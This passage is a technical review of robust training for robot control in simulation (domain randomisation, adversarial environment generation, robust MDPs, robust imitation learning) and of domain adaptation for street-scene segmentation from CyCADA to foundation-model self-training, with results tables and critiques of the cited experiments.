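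Results on the training groups are not reliable evidence about a new group, because those groups are the ones for which somebody had already collected data, and training raised performance on exactly those groups. If a robot's developers had instead drawn seven groups at random from all those it might ever meet, and had not trained on any of them, the chance that the next random group would be worse than all seven would be at most one in eight. The policies of Hejna and colleagues learned from 11 groups of robot data but failed on two more, which were only a toy kitchen and a tabletop in another laboratory.

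## Robust training over environments and physics

Group DRO can only reweight existing data. A simulator can produce conditions that no robot has recorded, such as a slippery floor or an oddly shaped mug, and compute what happens when the robot acts in them. Engineers can therefore train a policy over a range of simulated environments and physical settings.

### Domain randomisation

The usual way to do this is domain randomisation. The engineer lists the simulator's uncertain settings, such as friction, mass, lighting and surface textures, gives each a range, and draws new values at random for each training episode. Training looks for the policy with the best average result:

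max over π of E( J(π, ω) ), with ω drawn from ρ.

J(π, ω) is the expected return of policy π in a simulator with settings ω, and ρ is the distribution from which the engineer draws the settings. The engineer hopes that the physical world will resemble one of these draws. According to *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021), engineers usually first build a simulator close to the physical system and calibrate it, so that random variation around it can cover the real conditions. The policy can then run on the physical robot without further training. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) mentions a drone that learned to fly in visually randomised simulations and then flew in reality.

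A policy with memory can infer an object's weight from the arm's recent movements, whereas a policy that reacts only to the current observation has to find one compromise for heavy and light objects. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) found that policies with memory handled more variation in training and worked better under real physics, even when the simulator was poorly calibrated.

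Domain randomisation has the same weakness as ERM because it optimises an average, which rare and difficult settings hardly affect. In *Active Domain Randomization*, Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019) found that sampling settings uniformly can produce mediocre policies whose performance varies widely. They instead trained more often on settings where the policy behaves differently than in a reference simulator.

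DRO goes further and replaces the random draw with an adversarial one:

max over π of min over Q in U of E( J(π, ω) ), with ω drawn from Q.

The ambiguity set U has to exclude impossible conditions. Otherwise the adversary could set friction to zero, and no walking policy would do better than any other.

### Generating adversarial environments

Some environments are hard to describe with a short list of settings. A mug's shape, for example, is a mesh of thousands of points, and moving those points at random mostly produces unrealistic shapes. *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning via Adversarial Environment Generation* (Ren and Majumdar, 2021) introduces DRAGEN, a method that trains a neural network to learn how realistic environments vary, then searches those variations for difficult cases.

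The network is an autoencoder. Its encoder compresses an environment into a short list of numbers z, 16 for an image and 128 for an object, and its decoder turns such a list back into an environment. The space of these lists is the latent space. The ambiguity set is a Wasserstein ball around the training environments, with distance measured in the latent space. After training an initial policy, the method repeats five steps, 30 times in the experiments:

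1. Run the current policy in simulation on every environment in the dataset and record its cost, which is high when the policy does badly.
2. Train the autoencoder, together with a small network that predicts this cost from z.
3. Pick some environments at random and move each one's z in the direction that raises predicted cost − λ × distance moved.
4. Decode the new lists into environments and add them to the dataset.
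5. Retrain the policy on the enlarged dataset.

The third step, gradient ascent, needs the cost predictor because the simulator provides no gradient. Training also limits how fast the predicted cost can change with distance, so environments that differ greatly in difficulty must be far apart. The limit is meant to make distance reflect changes that may affect whether a gripper can lift a mug, such as narrowing its opening, rather than changes that hardly matter, such as a new colour. Another penalty keeps the numbers in z small, because the network could otherwise satisfy the limit by stretching the whole space.

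The paper's theoretical bound covers the predicted cost, not the true cost. In practice, the method also uses a penalty λ instead of a fixed radius and stops the ascent once the predicted cost has risen by a set fraction of its range. It therefore gives no numerical guarantee for a physical robot, and the evidence for it comes from experiments.

### A pendulum and a robot arm

In the simulated pendulum task, a camera sits on the pendulum and faces a picture. The policy must swing the pendulum up and balance it using only the camera images. In one version, each of 200 training pictures shows a coloured ellipse on a coloured background. The test pictures change the ellipse's position or size. A reward of 0 means the pendulum hangs still, and a reward of 1 matches that of a policy that receives the pendulum's true state.

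| Ellipse | Training pictures only | With Gaussian noise added | With adversarial pictures added |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.892 | 0.892 | 0.858 |
| Closer to the centre | 0.359 | 0.357 | 0.432 |
| Farther from the centre | 0.517 | 0.499 | 0.577 |
| Smaller | 0.714 | 0.699 | 0.761 |
| Larger | 0.669 | 0.681 | 0.740 |

The adversarial pictures improved performance on every shifted test and slightly reduced it on the original one. The improvement was modest under the worst shift, with the ellipse closer to the centre, where the reward was still only half its training value.

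Another version used pictures of handwritten digits, with test digits from a different collection that had more cursive writing. The method did best on five of the seven digits tested and about as well as the strongest competing method on the other two. With the digit 6, Ren and Majumdar also varied the strength of the adversary. The reward was 0.842 when the target for each ascent was to raise the predicted cost by 20% of its range. With a target of 50%, the reward was 0.514, which was worse than the 0.733 from training without any added pictures.

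In the grasping task, a robot arm receives a depth image from above and chooses where and at what angle to grip an object. Ren and Majumdar divided 60 categories of synthetic objects between a training set of 255 objects and a test set of 205. A cost function based only on whether the grasp succeeded was too coarse to produce varied shapes, so they used the lowest friction at which the policy could lift the object, measured in steps of 0.05.

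They compared the method with a form of domain randomisation that joins simple shapes at random into new objects, most of which looked unlike anything a robot would pick up. They also tested EGAD, a published set of objects that vary widely in complexity and grasp difficulty. After training in simulation, they ran three policies from each method on a physical Franka arm, using the same 40 common objects for each policy.

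| Training objects | Success on training objects in simulation | Objects lifted by the physical arm, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Original objects only | 89.0% | 34, 34, 33 |
| Domain randomisation | 86.6% | 36, 36, 36 |
| EGAD objects | 87.5% | 37, 36, 36 |
| Adversarial generation | 91.1% | 39, 39, 38 |

The policy trained with adversarial generation failed on 4 of 120 attempts, and the one trained with domain randomisation failed on 12. The gap would be about two standard errors if the attempts were independent, but the three policies attempted the same objects, so the evidence is weaker. Every policy failed on a wooden cube almost as wide as the open gripper. The domain randomisation policy also beat the policy trained on the original objects on the physical arm, even though it did worse on the training objects in simulation.

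"Unseen" means something different in each test. The pendulum was tested on a familiar ellipse in a new place, or a familiar digit in someone else's handwriting. The arm was tested on new categories of object and on real objects instead of synthetic ones, which is a larger change, but the right response was always to lift the object. A full cup of coffee would get the same score as an empty cup of the same shape, although a household robot should handle them differently.

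### Robust Markov decision processes

In these experiments, an environment stays the same for a whole episode. A robust Markov decision process lets the adversary interfere at every step. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, set out the ordinary version. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a transition kernel P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that s′ is the next state. The value of a state is the average, over the actions the policy may take, of the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The robust version replaces the known transition probabilities with the worst ones in an ambiguity set U(s, a):

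V(s) = average over a of [ r(s, a) + γ × min over p in U(s, a) of E_p( V(s′) ) ].

Suppose a drone has to choose between two routes. In the simulator, the short route leads to a position with a value of 10 in 90% of cases and 2 in the other 10%. The long route always leads to a position with a value of 8.5. Leaving aside immediate rewards and discounting, the short route is worth 9.2, so a drone trained in the ordinary way takes it. With a KL limit of 0.1, the adversary can raise the chance of the bad position from 10% to about 26%. The short route is then worth about 7.9, so a drone trained robustly takes the long one.

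The long route's value stays at 8.5 no matter how large the limit is. If the real route has a crane that the simulator lacks, a KL set leaves out the crane, as it left out the truck.

The equation usually relies on rectangularity, the assumption that the adversary chooses transition probabilities independently for each state and action. If rewards are also bounded and γ is below 1, applying the equation repeatedly converges to a single robust value. The policy's expected return is at least this value if the real transition probabilities are in the set. Rectangularity suits gusts of wind, which change from moment to moment, but it is too pessimistic about a parcel's mass because it lets the adversary change the mass at every step.

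In *Policy Regularized Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes with Linear Function Approximation*, Gu, He and colleagues (2025) present the framework as a possible answer to the sim-to-real gap and trace the idea back to 1973. They also describe a softer version, in which the adversary may choose any transition probabilities but is penalised for moving away from the simulator's. Their own algorithm keeps the policy close to a trusted reference policy. They prove that the learned policy's average shortfall from the best robust policy shrinks roughly as 1/√K over K training episodes, so halving it takes about four times as many episodes. The proof assumes that the transition probabilities are a linear function of known features. They test the algorithm on a simulated problem built to satisfy this assumption, which probably would not hold for a camera-guided robot.

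### Robust adversarial policy optimisation

For physical systems with many dimensions, solving the inner minimum at every step is too slow. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization under Dynamics Uncertainty*, propose an approximation that works with standard reinforcement learning. It begins with the same dual formula as KL-based DRO, now written for values instead of losses:

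min over p of E_p(V) = max over η > 0 of [ −(1/η) log E( exp(−ηV) ) − ε/η ].

The average on the right uses the simulator's own transition probabilities, and ε is the KL limit. Kim and Sreenath call η the dual temperature. It is the inverse of λ in the formula for KL-based DRO, so a larger η makes the adversary favour bad outcomes more strongly. In the example with two routes, the best η for the short route is about 0.14, and the formula again gives 7.9.

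The best η differs for every state and action, so a small network called AdvNet predicts it, and a quick numerical search corrects the prediction so that it meets the KL limit. An error in η has a limited effect because the resulting error in the robust value grows with the square of the error in η. Sampling 16 possible next states and assuming the worst of them would be simpler, but it would need a KL limit of log 16, about 2.8, and would make the policy far too cautious.

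A separate adversary chooses among simulators. Kim and Sreenath train with an ensemble of simulators that have different physical parameters, and give simulator k the weight

w_k ∝ ρ_k exp(−β h_k).

Here ρ_k is the original weight of simulator k, and h_k is the average value of the states that the current policy reaches in it. Another KL limit determines β. Suppose three simulators with light, medium and heavy loads have equal original weights and h_k values of 9, 8 and 5. With β = 0.3, the heavy-load simulator gets 59% of the weight. ProMix uses the same exponential rule to weight datasets in a mixture, whereas here the rule weights simulators with different physics.

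Kim and Sreenath tested the method on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, and scaled its mass, inertia, friction and motor torque one at a time from 0.5 to 1.5 times the normal value. Within the training range of 0.8 to 1.2, the method did about as well as PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Outside it, PPO's returns collapsed, domain randomisation only delayed the decline, and the new method kept most of its performance. Removing either adversary made the policy less robust, and removing both caused the steepest drop.

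In a harder test, a simulated quadrotor (a drone with four propellers) had to move a load, hung from a flexible cable, along a set path. In training, the load weighed up to 0.25 kg and the cable was up to 0.5 m long. In the shifted test, the load weighed 0.5 kg, nearly twice as much as the 0.28 kg drone, the cable was 1 m long, and the range of the random forces was doubled. Two of the other methods in the comparison also train against difficult conditions. EPOpt trains on the simulators in which the policy does worst, much like CVaR, and RARL trains a second policy to disturb the robot.

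| Method | Tracking error, familiar conditions | Tracking error, shifted conditions | Crashes, shifted conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7.5 cm | 18.2 cm | 40% |
| PPO with domain randomisation | 7.8 cm | 14.6 cm | 12% |
| EPOpt | 9.1 cm | 13.9 cm | 16% |
| RARL | 8.4 cm | 15.2 cm | 25% |
| Robust adversarial policy optimisation | 7.6 cm | 9.4 cm | 0% |

The tracking errors exclude flights that crashed, which if anything makes the rival methods look better than they are. The crash rates are less certain. The paper bases them on 20 episodes, but 20 episodes cannot produce rates of 12% or 16%. If the new method flew only 20 times, it would have about a 5% chance of recording no crashes even with a true crash rate as high as 14%.

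The theory does not explain the success outside the training range. A KL limit lets the adversary reweight the simulators in the ensemble but not add a new one, so a 0.5 kg load is outside the set if no training simulator had one. Training on the hardest conditions inside the range probably gave the policy some useful margin beyond it. Only testing can show how far that margin extends, and all of these tests were in simulation.

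### Separating two sources of error in imitation learning

A robot that learns from demonstrations can leave the expert's path because its policy is imperfect or because the physics differ from the model. Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, handle these two causes separately. They define the total imitation gap as the expected distance between the robot's true state and the expert's, at the moment when this distance is greatest. By the triangle inequality,

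total gap ≤ policy gap + uncertainty gap.

The policy gap is the distance between the learned policy's path and the expert's path when both follow the known model. The uncertainty gap is the distance between the learned policy's path in that model and the robot's real path.

Taylor series imitation learning aims to reduce the policy gap by training the policy to match both the expert's actions and their derivatives, meaning how the expert's action would change if the state were slightly different. A policy trained this way tends to steer the robot back when it drifts off the path, as the expert would.

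A low-level controller reduces the uncertainty gap and needs no training. It predicts the robot's next state from the known model, compares the prediction with the measured state, and estimates the disturbance from the difference. It then smooths this estimate and adds a command to cancel the disturbance. For instance, if a gust pushes a drone left, the controller adds thrust to the right without having to identify the cause as wind.

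Gahlawat and colleagues combine two theorems. The first gives a computable bound on the policy gap that holds with high probability and shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. The second gives a bound on the uncertainty gap that can be known in advance and does not depend on n. The total gap is therefore below the sum of the two bounds. In earlier forms of DRO, an engineer chooses a Wasserstein ball and hopes that it contains the real distribution. Here, the controller keeps the distribution of the robot's states within a ball of known radius around the distribution the model predicts.

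This guarantee has demanding conditions. The engineer must know upper limits on the unknown forces and noise. Under the expert's control, nearby paths must converge at a known rate, and both policies must be smooth. The learned policy's path in the model must also stay bounded, which the training method does not ensure. For this reason, the combined bound compares the robot with the demonstrations collected, not with everything the expert might do. In a simulated system with four state variables and 20 demonstrations, the learned policy became unstable when the researchers added unknown forces and noise, but it remained stable over 100 test runs with the controller.

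### The drone that avoids an unsafe region

A robot that stays close to the expert can still be unsafe if the expert had little room for error. In *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning*, Aboudonia and Hovakimyan (2026) therefore add robustness and safety to the training. At each point of a demonstration, they place a Wasserstein ball around the expert's state and train the policy to match the expert under the worst distribution in the ball. The demonstrations don't include the expert's actions at these nearby states, so the researchers estimate them from the expert's action and its derivatives on the demonstrated path.

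The safety part penalises the policy when its next state could break a limit, as judged by the worst-case CVaR over a ball of distributions. For straight boundaries, this means the robot has to stay at least ρ/√(δ/n_c) from each one, where ρ is the ball's radius, δ is the permitted risk and n_c is the number of boundaries. With two boundaries, a permitted risk of 10% and a radius of 2 cm, the margin is about 9 cm.

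Aboudonia and Hovakimyan prove that random noise moves the modelled robot only a finite distance from its noise-free path over a finite flight. They also prove that the new training objective reduces to the old one when there is no uncertainty. They do not prove the trained policy is safe. The right radius depends on the policy that training is meant to produce, so they chose it empirically. Breaking a limit only adds a penalty to the loss, so training can still produce a policy that sometimes breaks limits.

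In Aboudonia and Hovakimyan's case study, a simulated drone learned from ten demonstrations to fly in a circle that just touches the edges of the safe region. The disturbances were forces that rose and fell with random strengths and frequencies. The standard policy flew the circle well without disturbances but drifted away from it with them. Adding the low-level controller brought the drone closer to the circle again. The drone still entered the unsafe region in all three cases, as expected on a path with no margin. Only the policy with the robust and safe training avoided the unsafe region, by leaving the circle near the edges. They plot the flight paths but give no failure rates.

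### What the adversary could not change

All the adversaries in these studies had a limited range of moves.

| Method | What could vary | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | Any setting the engineer lists, such as texture, lighting, friction or mass | The task and its reward |
| Adversarial environment generation | Pictures behind the pendulum, shapes of objects | Balance the pendulum, lift the object |
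| Robust adversarial policy optimisation | Mass, inertia, friction, motor torque, cable length, random forces | The path to follow, or the reward for walking |
| Distributionally robust imitation learning | Unknown forces such as wind, noise, starting position | The expert's choice of action in each state |
| The version with a safety term | Unknown forces, noise, the drone's state near the expert's path | The expert's choices and the limits of the safe region |

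None of the experiments included a change in meaning. The safe drone came closest, since it learned to depart from its demonstrations, but the engineers had specified the unsafe region. If a crowd gathered under another part of the circle, a drone using the same policy would keep flying over it.

The mathematics allows such changes. A simulator could include many versions of the truck with its traffic lights, and a reward function could penalise a car for stopping behind it. But, as with the groups in group DRO, someone would have to think of the truck first and then decide what the car should do.

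For the variations these studies did cover, nobody has to decide how to label each new example. When an adversary produces a strange new mug, the simulator calculates whether the gripper can lift it. This gives robust training in simulation an advantage over the image methods, which rely on the assumption that an altered picture keeps its label. The advantage disappears when the right action depends on what something means, because a physics simulator can calculate how quickly a car would stop behind the truck but not whether it should stop.

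## CyCADA on digits and street scenes

A program that draws a street scene can record which object each pixel belongs to, so labelling its images takes almost no extra work. Photographs have no such record. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2018) report in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* that each image in Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs from mostly German cities, took about 90 minutes to label. At that rate, the 2,975 labelled training images took about 4,500 hours.

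Models trained on synthetic images do badly on photographs. *CyCADA* (Hoffman, Tzeng and colleagues, 2017) studies this problem in semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns every pixel to a class such as road or person. A network trained on video game images correctly labelled 54% of the pixels in real street photographs, compared with 93% when the same network was trained on labelled photographs. The paper's method, cycle-consistent adversarial domain adaptation (CyCADA), uses labelled synthetic images and unlabelled real ones to reduce this gap.

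Domain-adversarial training can use the same data, but Hoffman and colleagues saw two weaknesses in it. It makes the two sets of features similar overall without matching them class by class, so a car in a photograph may get the features of a synthetic bicycle. It also works on the later layers of a network, where it can miss differences in colour and texture that matter for labelling individual pixels.

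Other researchers had translated the images themselves into the style of the target domain. This had worked only on fairly small images and limited shifts, and it could change the content as well as the style. For example, a system might turn a line drawing of a cat into a photograph of a dog. CyCADA combines image translation with feature alignment and adds two losses meant to preserve the content.

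### The five losses

Let x_S be a source image with label y_S, and x_T an unlabelled target image. The network G translates source images into the target style, and the network H does the reverse. Let p_f(y | x) be the probability that a classifier f assigns to class y for image x.

The task loss is ordinary cross-entropy, applied to translated images with their original labels:

−E( log p_f( y_S | G(x_S) ) ).

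The classifier f trained this way is the target model, which will run on real images. The method depends on the original label still being correct after translation.

The adversarial image loss makes the translated images look like target images:

E( log D(x_T) ) + E( log(1 − D(G(x_S))) ).

D is a discriminator that outputs the probability that an image is a real target image. Training D raises this loss, and training G lowers it. H is trained with a corresponding loss that uses a second discriminator. Neither loss depends on whether an output has the same content as its input, so G could turn every photographed 3 into a convincing handwritten 8.

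The cycle-consistency loss penalises translations that cannot be reversed:

E‖H(G(x_S)) − x_S‖₁ + E‖G(H(x_T)) − x_T‖₁.

Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between pixels. The loss comes from CycleGAN, which learns to translate between two unpaired collections of images. Wang and Deng (2022), in *Cycle Label-Consistent Networks for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, credit CycleGAN with introducing cycle consistency into deep domain adaptation, and note that DualGAN and DiscoGAN proposed a similar idea at the same time.

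A simpler alternative is to penalise the difference between the translated image and the original. Hoffman and colleagues tried an earlier method of this kind on street scenes. A strong penalty left the game image nearly unchanged, while with weaker ones the content became unrecognisable. The resulting segmentation was worse than with no adaptation. The cycle loss, by contrast, allows large changes in appearance as long as H can undo them.

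The semantic-consistency loss uses a classifier f_S, trained on the source images and then frozen:

−E( log p_{f_S}( c(x_S) | G(x_S) ) ) − E( log p_{f_S}( c(x_T) | H(x_T) ) ).

Here c(x) is the class to which f_S assigns the highest probability before x is translated. The loss is high when f_S assigns that class a low probability after translation. Because f_S was never trained on target images, its predictions for them are unreliable.

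The adversarial feature loss has the same form as the image loss, but its discriminator receives the target model's features instead of pixels. It aligns features as in domain-adversarial training, except that the source images have already been translated. The full objective is the sum of all these losses.

### One digit's path through the system

Suppose the source is SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the target is MNIST, and the image shows a 3. The source classifier f_S classifies it as a 3, and G redraws it in the style of a handwritten digit. The discriminator gives the result a 20% chance of being a real MNIST image, so the image contributes log 0.8, or −0.22, to the adversarial loss. If G improves until the discriminator's output is 50%, the contribution falls to −0.69.

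Meanwhile, f_S classifies the redrawn digit. If it gives class 3 a probability of 60%, the semantic loss is 0.51. If the redrawn digit looks more like an 8 and the probability of a 3 is 5%, the loss is 3.0, so training pushes G strongly away from that translation. H turns the redrawn digit back into a house number, and the cycle loss compares the result with the original photograph pixel by pixel. Finally, the target model trains on the redrawn digit with the label 3.

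Training everything at once would have needed more memory than Hoffman and colleagues had, so they worked in stages:

1. Train f_S on the labelled source images.
2. Train G, H and the image discriminators, using the cycle and semantic losses.
3. Train the target model on the translated images with their original labels.
4. Align the target model's features for translated images with its features for real target images.

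In the last stage, CyCADA updates the target model only while the feature discriminator's recent accuracy is above 60%, because training could otherwise become unstable. The stage ends if the discriminator does not reach that level during a full pass through the data. The translators are fixed by this stage, so feature alignment cannot correct a bad translation.

### Results on digits

Hoffman and colleagues tested three shifts between MNIST, SVHN and USPS, a set of handwritten digits from postal envelopes. The table also includes ADDA, an earlier method that aligns only features.

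| Training | MNIST to USPS | USPS to MNIST | SVHN to MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source images only | 82.2% | 69.6% | 67.1% |
| ADDA | 89.4% | 90.1% | 76.0% |
| CyCADA, image translation only | 95.6% | 96.4% | 70.3% |
| CyCADA, translation and feature alignment | 95.6% | 96.5% | 90.4% |
| Labelled target images | 96.3% | 99.2% | 99.2% |

Image translation accounted for nearly all of the improvement between the two handwritten collections. From house numbers to handwriting, translation alone added only 3.2 points. ADDA gained 8.9 points over the unadapted model, and the full CyCADA gained 23.3, nearly twice the sum of the other two gains. Translated digits may be close enough to real ones for feature alignment to match the right classes, though the experiment did not test this. The most common remaining errors were between digits that can look alike in handwriting, such as 7 and 1.

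The semantic loss was essential. Without it, translation from SVHN to MNIST often changed digits at random. In the published examples, a house number becomes a convincing handwritten digit of the wrong class, and the return translation restores the original. The image and cycle losses are therefore both low, even though the translated image has the wrong label.

Suppose, for example, that G turns every 3 into an 8 and every 8 into a 3, and H does the reverse. Every image returns to its starting point, so the cycle loss is zero. If all digits are equally common in both collections, the translated images also match the real ones as a group, and no discriminator could detect the swap. The target model then learns to label every handwritten 8 as a 3.

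When Hoffman and colleagues removed the cycle loss instead, the return translation failed. Some labels still flipped because f_S is unreliable on handwriting, classifying only 67.1% of real MNIST digits correctly. They illustrate both effects only with example images, which do not show how often labels flipped.

Wang and Deng later applied the cycle to labels instead of pixels. Their method gives each target image the label of the nearest source class in feature space, then uses those labels to classify the source images again. The training loss penalises mismatches with the original source labels. On Office-31, a standard set of object photographs, this raised accuracy by 9.4 points over training on the source alone. But consistently mislabelled target images would also satisfy this loss. If handwritten 8s in the target lie closest to photographed 3s in the source, the method labels the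 8s as 3s, then uses them to label the photographed 3s correctly.

### Two ways to score a street scene

Pixel accuracy is the share of all pixels that a model labels correctly. Intersection over union (IoU) scores one class at a time. For bicycles, it is the number of pixels correctly labelled "bicycle", divided by the number that either show a bicycle or have that label. Mean IoU averages these scores over all classes, with each class counting equally.

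Suppose an image has 1,000 pixels, of which 900 show road, 90 show a car and 10 show a bicycle. A model labels all the road pixels correctly but mistakes 10 car pixels and the whole bicycle for road. Its pixel accuracy is 98%. Its IoU is 97.8% for road, 88.9% for the car and zero for the bicycle, so its mean IoU is 62.2%. The two measures diverge when a model does well on classes that fill most of the image and badly on small or rare ones.

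This pattern appeared in a test on SYNTHIA, a synthetic set of street scenes in different seasons. Hoffman and colleagues translated 10,852 labelled autumn images into winter scenes, using 7,654 unlabelled winter images as the target. They did not use feature alignment. Pixel accuracy in winter rose from 82.3% to 92.1%. CyCADA's IoU for pavements was 79.9%, against 20.8% for an earlier feature-alignment method. But its IoU was lower for pedestrians (49.1% against 59.5%), bicycles (46.2% against 54.6%) and traffic signs (45.0% against 50.0%).

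G also made an error in the translations by adding snow to the pavements but not to the roads, whereas real images from the winter set have snow on both. People can at least see such an error in a translated image, unlike an error in feature alignment.

### From a video game to real streets

The most demanding test used 24,966 labelled images from the game Grand Theft Auto V (the GTA5 dataset) and 19,998 unlabelled photographs from Cityscapes. The test set was another 500 Cityscapes photographs. These are the results with VGG16-FCN8s, an older segmentation network:

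| Training | Pixel accuracy | Mean IoU | Road | Car | Person | Traffic light | Bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game images only | 54.0% | 17.9% | 26.0% | 40.0% | 24.5% | 6.0% | 0.0% |
| CyCADA | 83.6% | 35.4% | 85.2% | 76.9% | 50.5% | 22.9% | 0.0% |
| Labelled Cityscapes photographs | 93.1% | 60.3% | 96.4% | 89.4% | 65.6% | 46.9% | 65.1% |

CyCADA closed about three quarters of the gap in pixel accuracy but only about two fifths in mean IoU. Much of the improvement in pixel accuracy came from roads, which fill much of most street photographs. A network with a pixel accuracy of 83.6% still had a bicycle score that rounded to zero in the table. Hoffman and colleagues attribute this to the scarcity of bicycles in the game images.

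Bicycle segmentation was better with DRN-26, a stronger network. Bicycle IoU rose from 1.4% without adaptation to 28.7% with image translation, then fell to 20.4% when feature alignment was added. With feature alignment, pixel accuracy rose from 75.4% to 82.3% and road IoU from 63.7% to 79.1%. An engineer who looked only at pixel accuracy would have missed the loss on bicycles.

None of the segmentation experiments used the semantic loss, because the extra segmentation network did not fit in memory alongside the translators and discriminators. The street-scene experiments therefore did not test the loss that prevented flipped labels on digits. The visible changes were mostly to colour and texture, such as less vivid colours and smoother roads, which may explain why translation worked fairly well without the semantic loss.

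The translator also tended to add a hood ornament at the bottom of the image, presumably because many Cityscapes photographs contain one. The adversarial loss rewards features that are common in the target images, whether or not they matter for the task.

### What the shared classes leave out

GTA5's game images look different from Cityscapes' photographs, but the benchmark uses only the classes they share. GTA5 has labels for 33 categories, according to *Decoupled Entropy Minimization* (2025), and the benchmark keeps the 19 that Cityscapes also has. The test photographs come from the same collection as the unlabelled training photographs. The results are therefore evidence that CyCADA can adapt to a new appearance of familiar classes when engineers already have thousands of photographs of the new conditions.

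These results do not show how a network handles unfamiliar objects, since none of the 19 classes is the right label for an elephant on the road. They also do not show how it handles unfamiliar arrangements, because it could score perfectly on the truck carrying traffic lights just by labelling the truck and the lights correctly.

The classes have not changed since then. *Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation* (2026) evaluates its method on five driving datasets that share 19 categories.

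### Self-training replaces CyCADA

Most leading methods for this benchmark now use self-training, in which a model generates labels for the target images and learns from them. Englert, Kerssies and Dubbelman (2025), in *What is the Added Value of UDA in the VFM Era?*, describe the usual procedure. It involves two copies of a network, a teacher and a student. The teacher assigns each pixel of an unlabelled photograph to its most likely class, which produces pseudo-labels. The student trains on synthetic images with true labels and on photographs with pseudo-labels. After each step, the teacher's parameters move slightly towards the student's:

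θ_teacher ← α θ_teacher + (1 − α) θ_student,

where α is close to 1, so that one bad step has little effect on the pseudo-labels. The loss on each photograph is multiplied by the share of its pixels on which the teacher's confidence exceeds a threshold. In a method called masked image consistency (MIC), the student must also reproduce the pseudo-labels from a photograph with many patches hidden, which teaches it to use the surrounding context.

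Self-training can reinforce a mistake about an unfamiliar object. Suppose an elephant fills 2% of a photograph and the teacher labels it "wall". If the teacher is confident about the rest of the photograph, the loss keeps at least 98% of its weight, and the student learns to label the elephant "wall" too.

Many researchers now start from a vision foundation model such as DINOv2, a large network pretrained on a vast collection of images. *VFM-UDA++* (Englert and Dubbelman, 2025) combines such a network with self-training. *Dual-Foundation Models for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) keeps a smaller segmentation network and uses two foundation models to guide its training. SAM divides the photographs into regions, which help to correct and extend the pseudo-labels. DINOv3 supplies a fixed reference point in feature space for each class.

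| Training, with GTA5 as the synthetic source | Network | Mean IoU on Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|
| CyCADA (2017) | VGG16-FCN8s | 35.4% |
| CyCADA (2017) | DRN-26 | 39.5% |
| Game images only (2025) | DINOv2-L | 71.8% |
| MIC (2023) | MiT-B5 | 75.9% |
| MIC guided by two foundation models (2026) | MiT-B5 | 77.4% |
| Self-training with a foundation model (2025) | DINOv2-L | 79.8% |
| Labelled Cityscapes photographs, no game images (2025) | DINOv2-L | 85.0% |

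Englert and Dubbelman reached 82.2% with more synthetic images and more varied photographs. Results on the classes where CyCADA failed are also much better now. *Dual-Foundation Models for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* reports an IoU of 70.0% for bicycles and 83.4% for trains, but with SYNTHIA as the source, the same method reaches only 10.3% for fences.

Adaptation accounts for only part of this progress. *Structured prototype regularization for synthetic-to-real driving scene parsing* (2026) compares about 30 adaptation methods on one older network, DeepLab-v2. The network's mean IoU is 37.1% without adaptation and 62.6% with the best method. DINOv2-L reaches 71.8% without adaptation, but its pretraining included real photographs, which gave it a large advantage over a network trained on street images mainly from a video game. Mean IoU, like pixel accuracy, can also hide a complete failure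 on one class. One method in the comparison averages 61.0% but has an IoU of 0.0% for trains.

### How much adaptation still adds

Englert and colleagues measured how much self-training adds to a modern foundation model. They trained the same network with and without unlabelled Cityscapes photographs, using several sets of labelled images.

| Labelled training images | Without adaptation | With adaptation |
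|---|---|---|
| GTA5 | 71.8% | 79.8% |
| GTA5, SYNTHIA and Synscapes | 75.9% | 80.8% |
| GTA5, SYNTHIA and UrbanSyn | 79.7% | 81.5% |
| Three collections of real street photographs | 83.0% | 82.7% |

The gain falls from 8.0 points to 1.8 as the synthetic data improve, and disappears when the labelled images are varied real photographs. *Rein++* (2025) reports similar results without target images, reaching 71.9% from GTA5 alone and 79.0% from three synthetic datasets. Better synthetic data also help adapted models. *MC-PanDA++* (2026) reports significant gains on a related task from replacing SYNTHIA with the more realistic UrbanSyn.

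Still, adaptation protects against a poor choice of training data. Replacing UrbanSyn with Synscapes lowered the unadapted model's score by 3.8 points and the adapted model's by only 0.7. Englert and colleagues doubt that self-training is necessary for autonomous driving in general, but see it as a fallback where the gap between domains is large and no labelled target images are available. A few labels may help more than either option. With true labels for 186 Cityscapes photographs, their adapted model reached 85.1%, the same as a model trained on the labels for all 2,975.

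Adapting to Cityscapes also improved results on other road scenes. With GTA5 as the source, mean IoU rose from 65.5% to 69.0% on WildDash2, a varied set of road scenes not used in training. However, robustness to one change in appearance does not guarantee robustness to another. *Rein++* tested a Cityscapes-trained model on artificially degraded photographs, at the most severe setting. Mean IoU was 81.5% after a change in brightness but only 6.2% with random pixel noise, compared with 27.2% for an older model on the same noise.

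Researchers are still working on adaptation to bad weather. *ICM* (2026) combines MIC with DINOv3 to adapt models from Cityscapes to photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and darkness, and improves on earlier methods by more than 1.9 points.

### Image translation since CyCADA

Researchers have continued to use image translation to produce training data. In *A Framework for Low-Effort Training Data Generation for Urban Semantic Segmentation*, Kalšan, Zavadski and colleagues (2025) adapt an image-generating diffusion model to produce Cityscapes-style photographs. They first train it on unlabelled Cityscapes photographs, then teach it to follow a label map, which marks the class of each pixel. It can then generate several photographs from the label map of any synthetic scene without using the synthetic image itself.

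SegFormer trained on GTA5 reached a mean IoU of 47.2% with the original game images, 67.9% with images translated by CycleGAN, and 70.8% with images translated by the diffusion model. The CycleGAN result is far above CyCADA's in 2017, partly because SegFormer is a newer segmentation network and partly because Kalšan and colleagues replaced the translated images' original labels with labels from a separate self-trained model.

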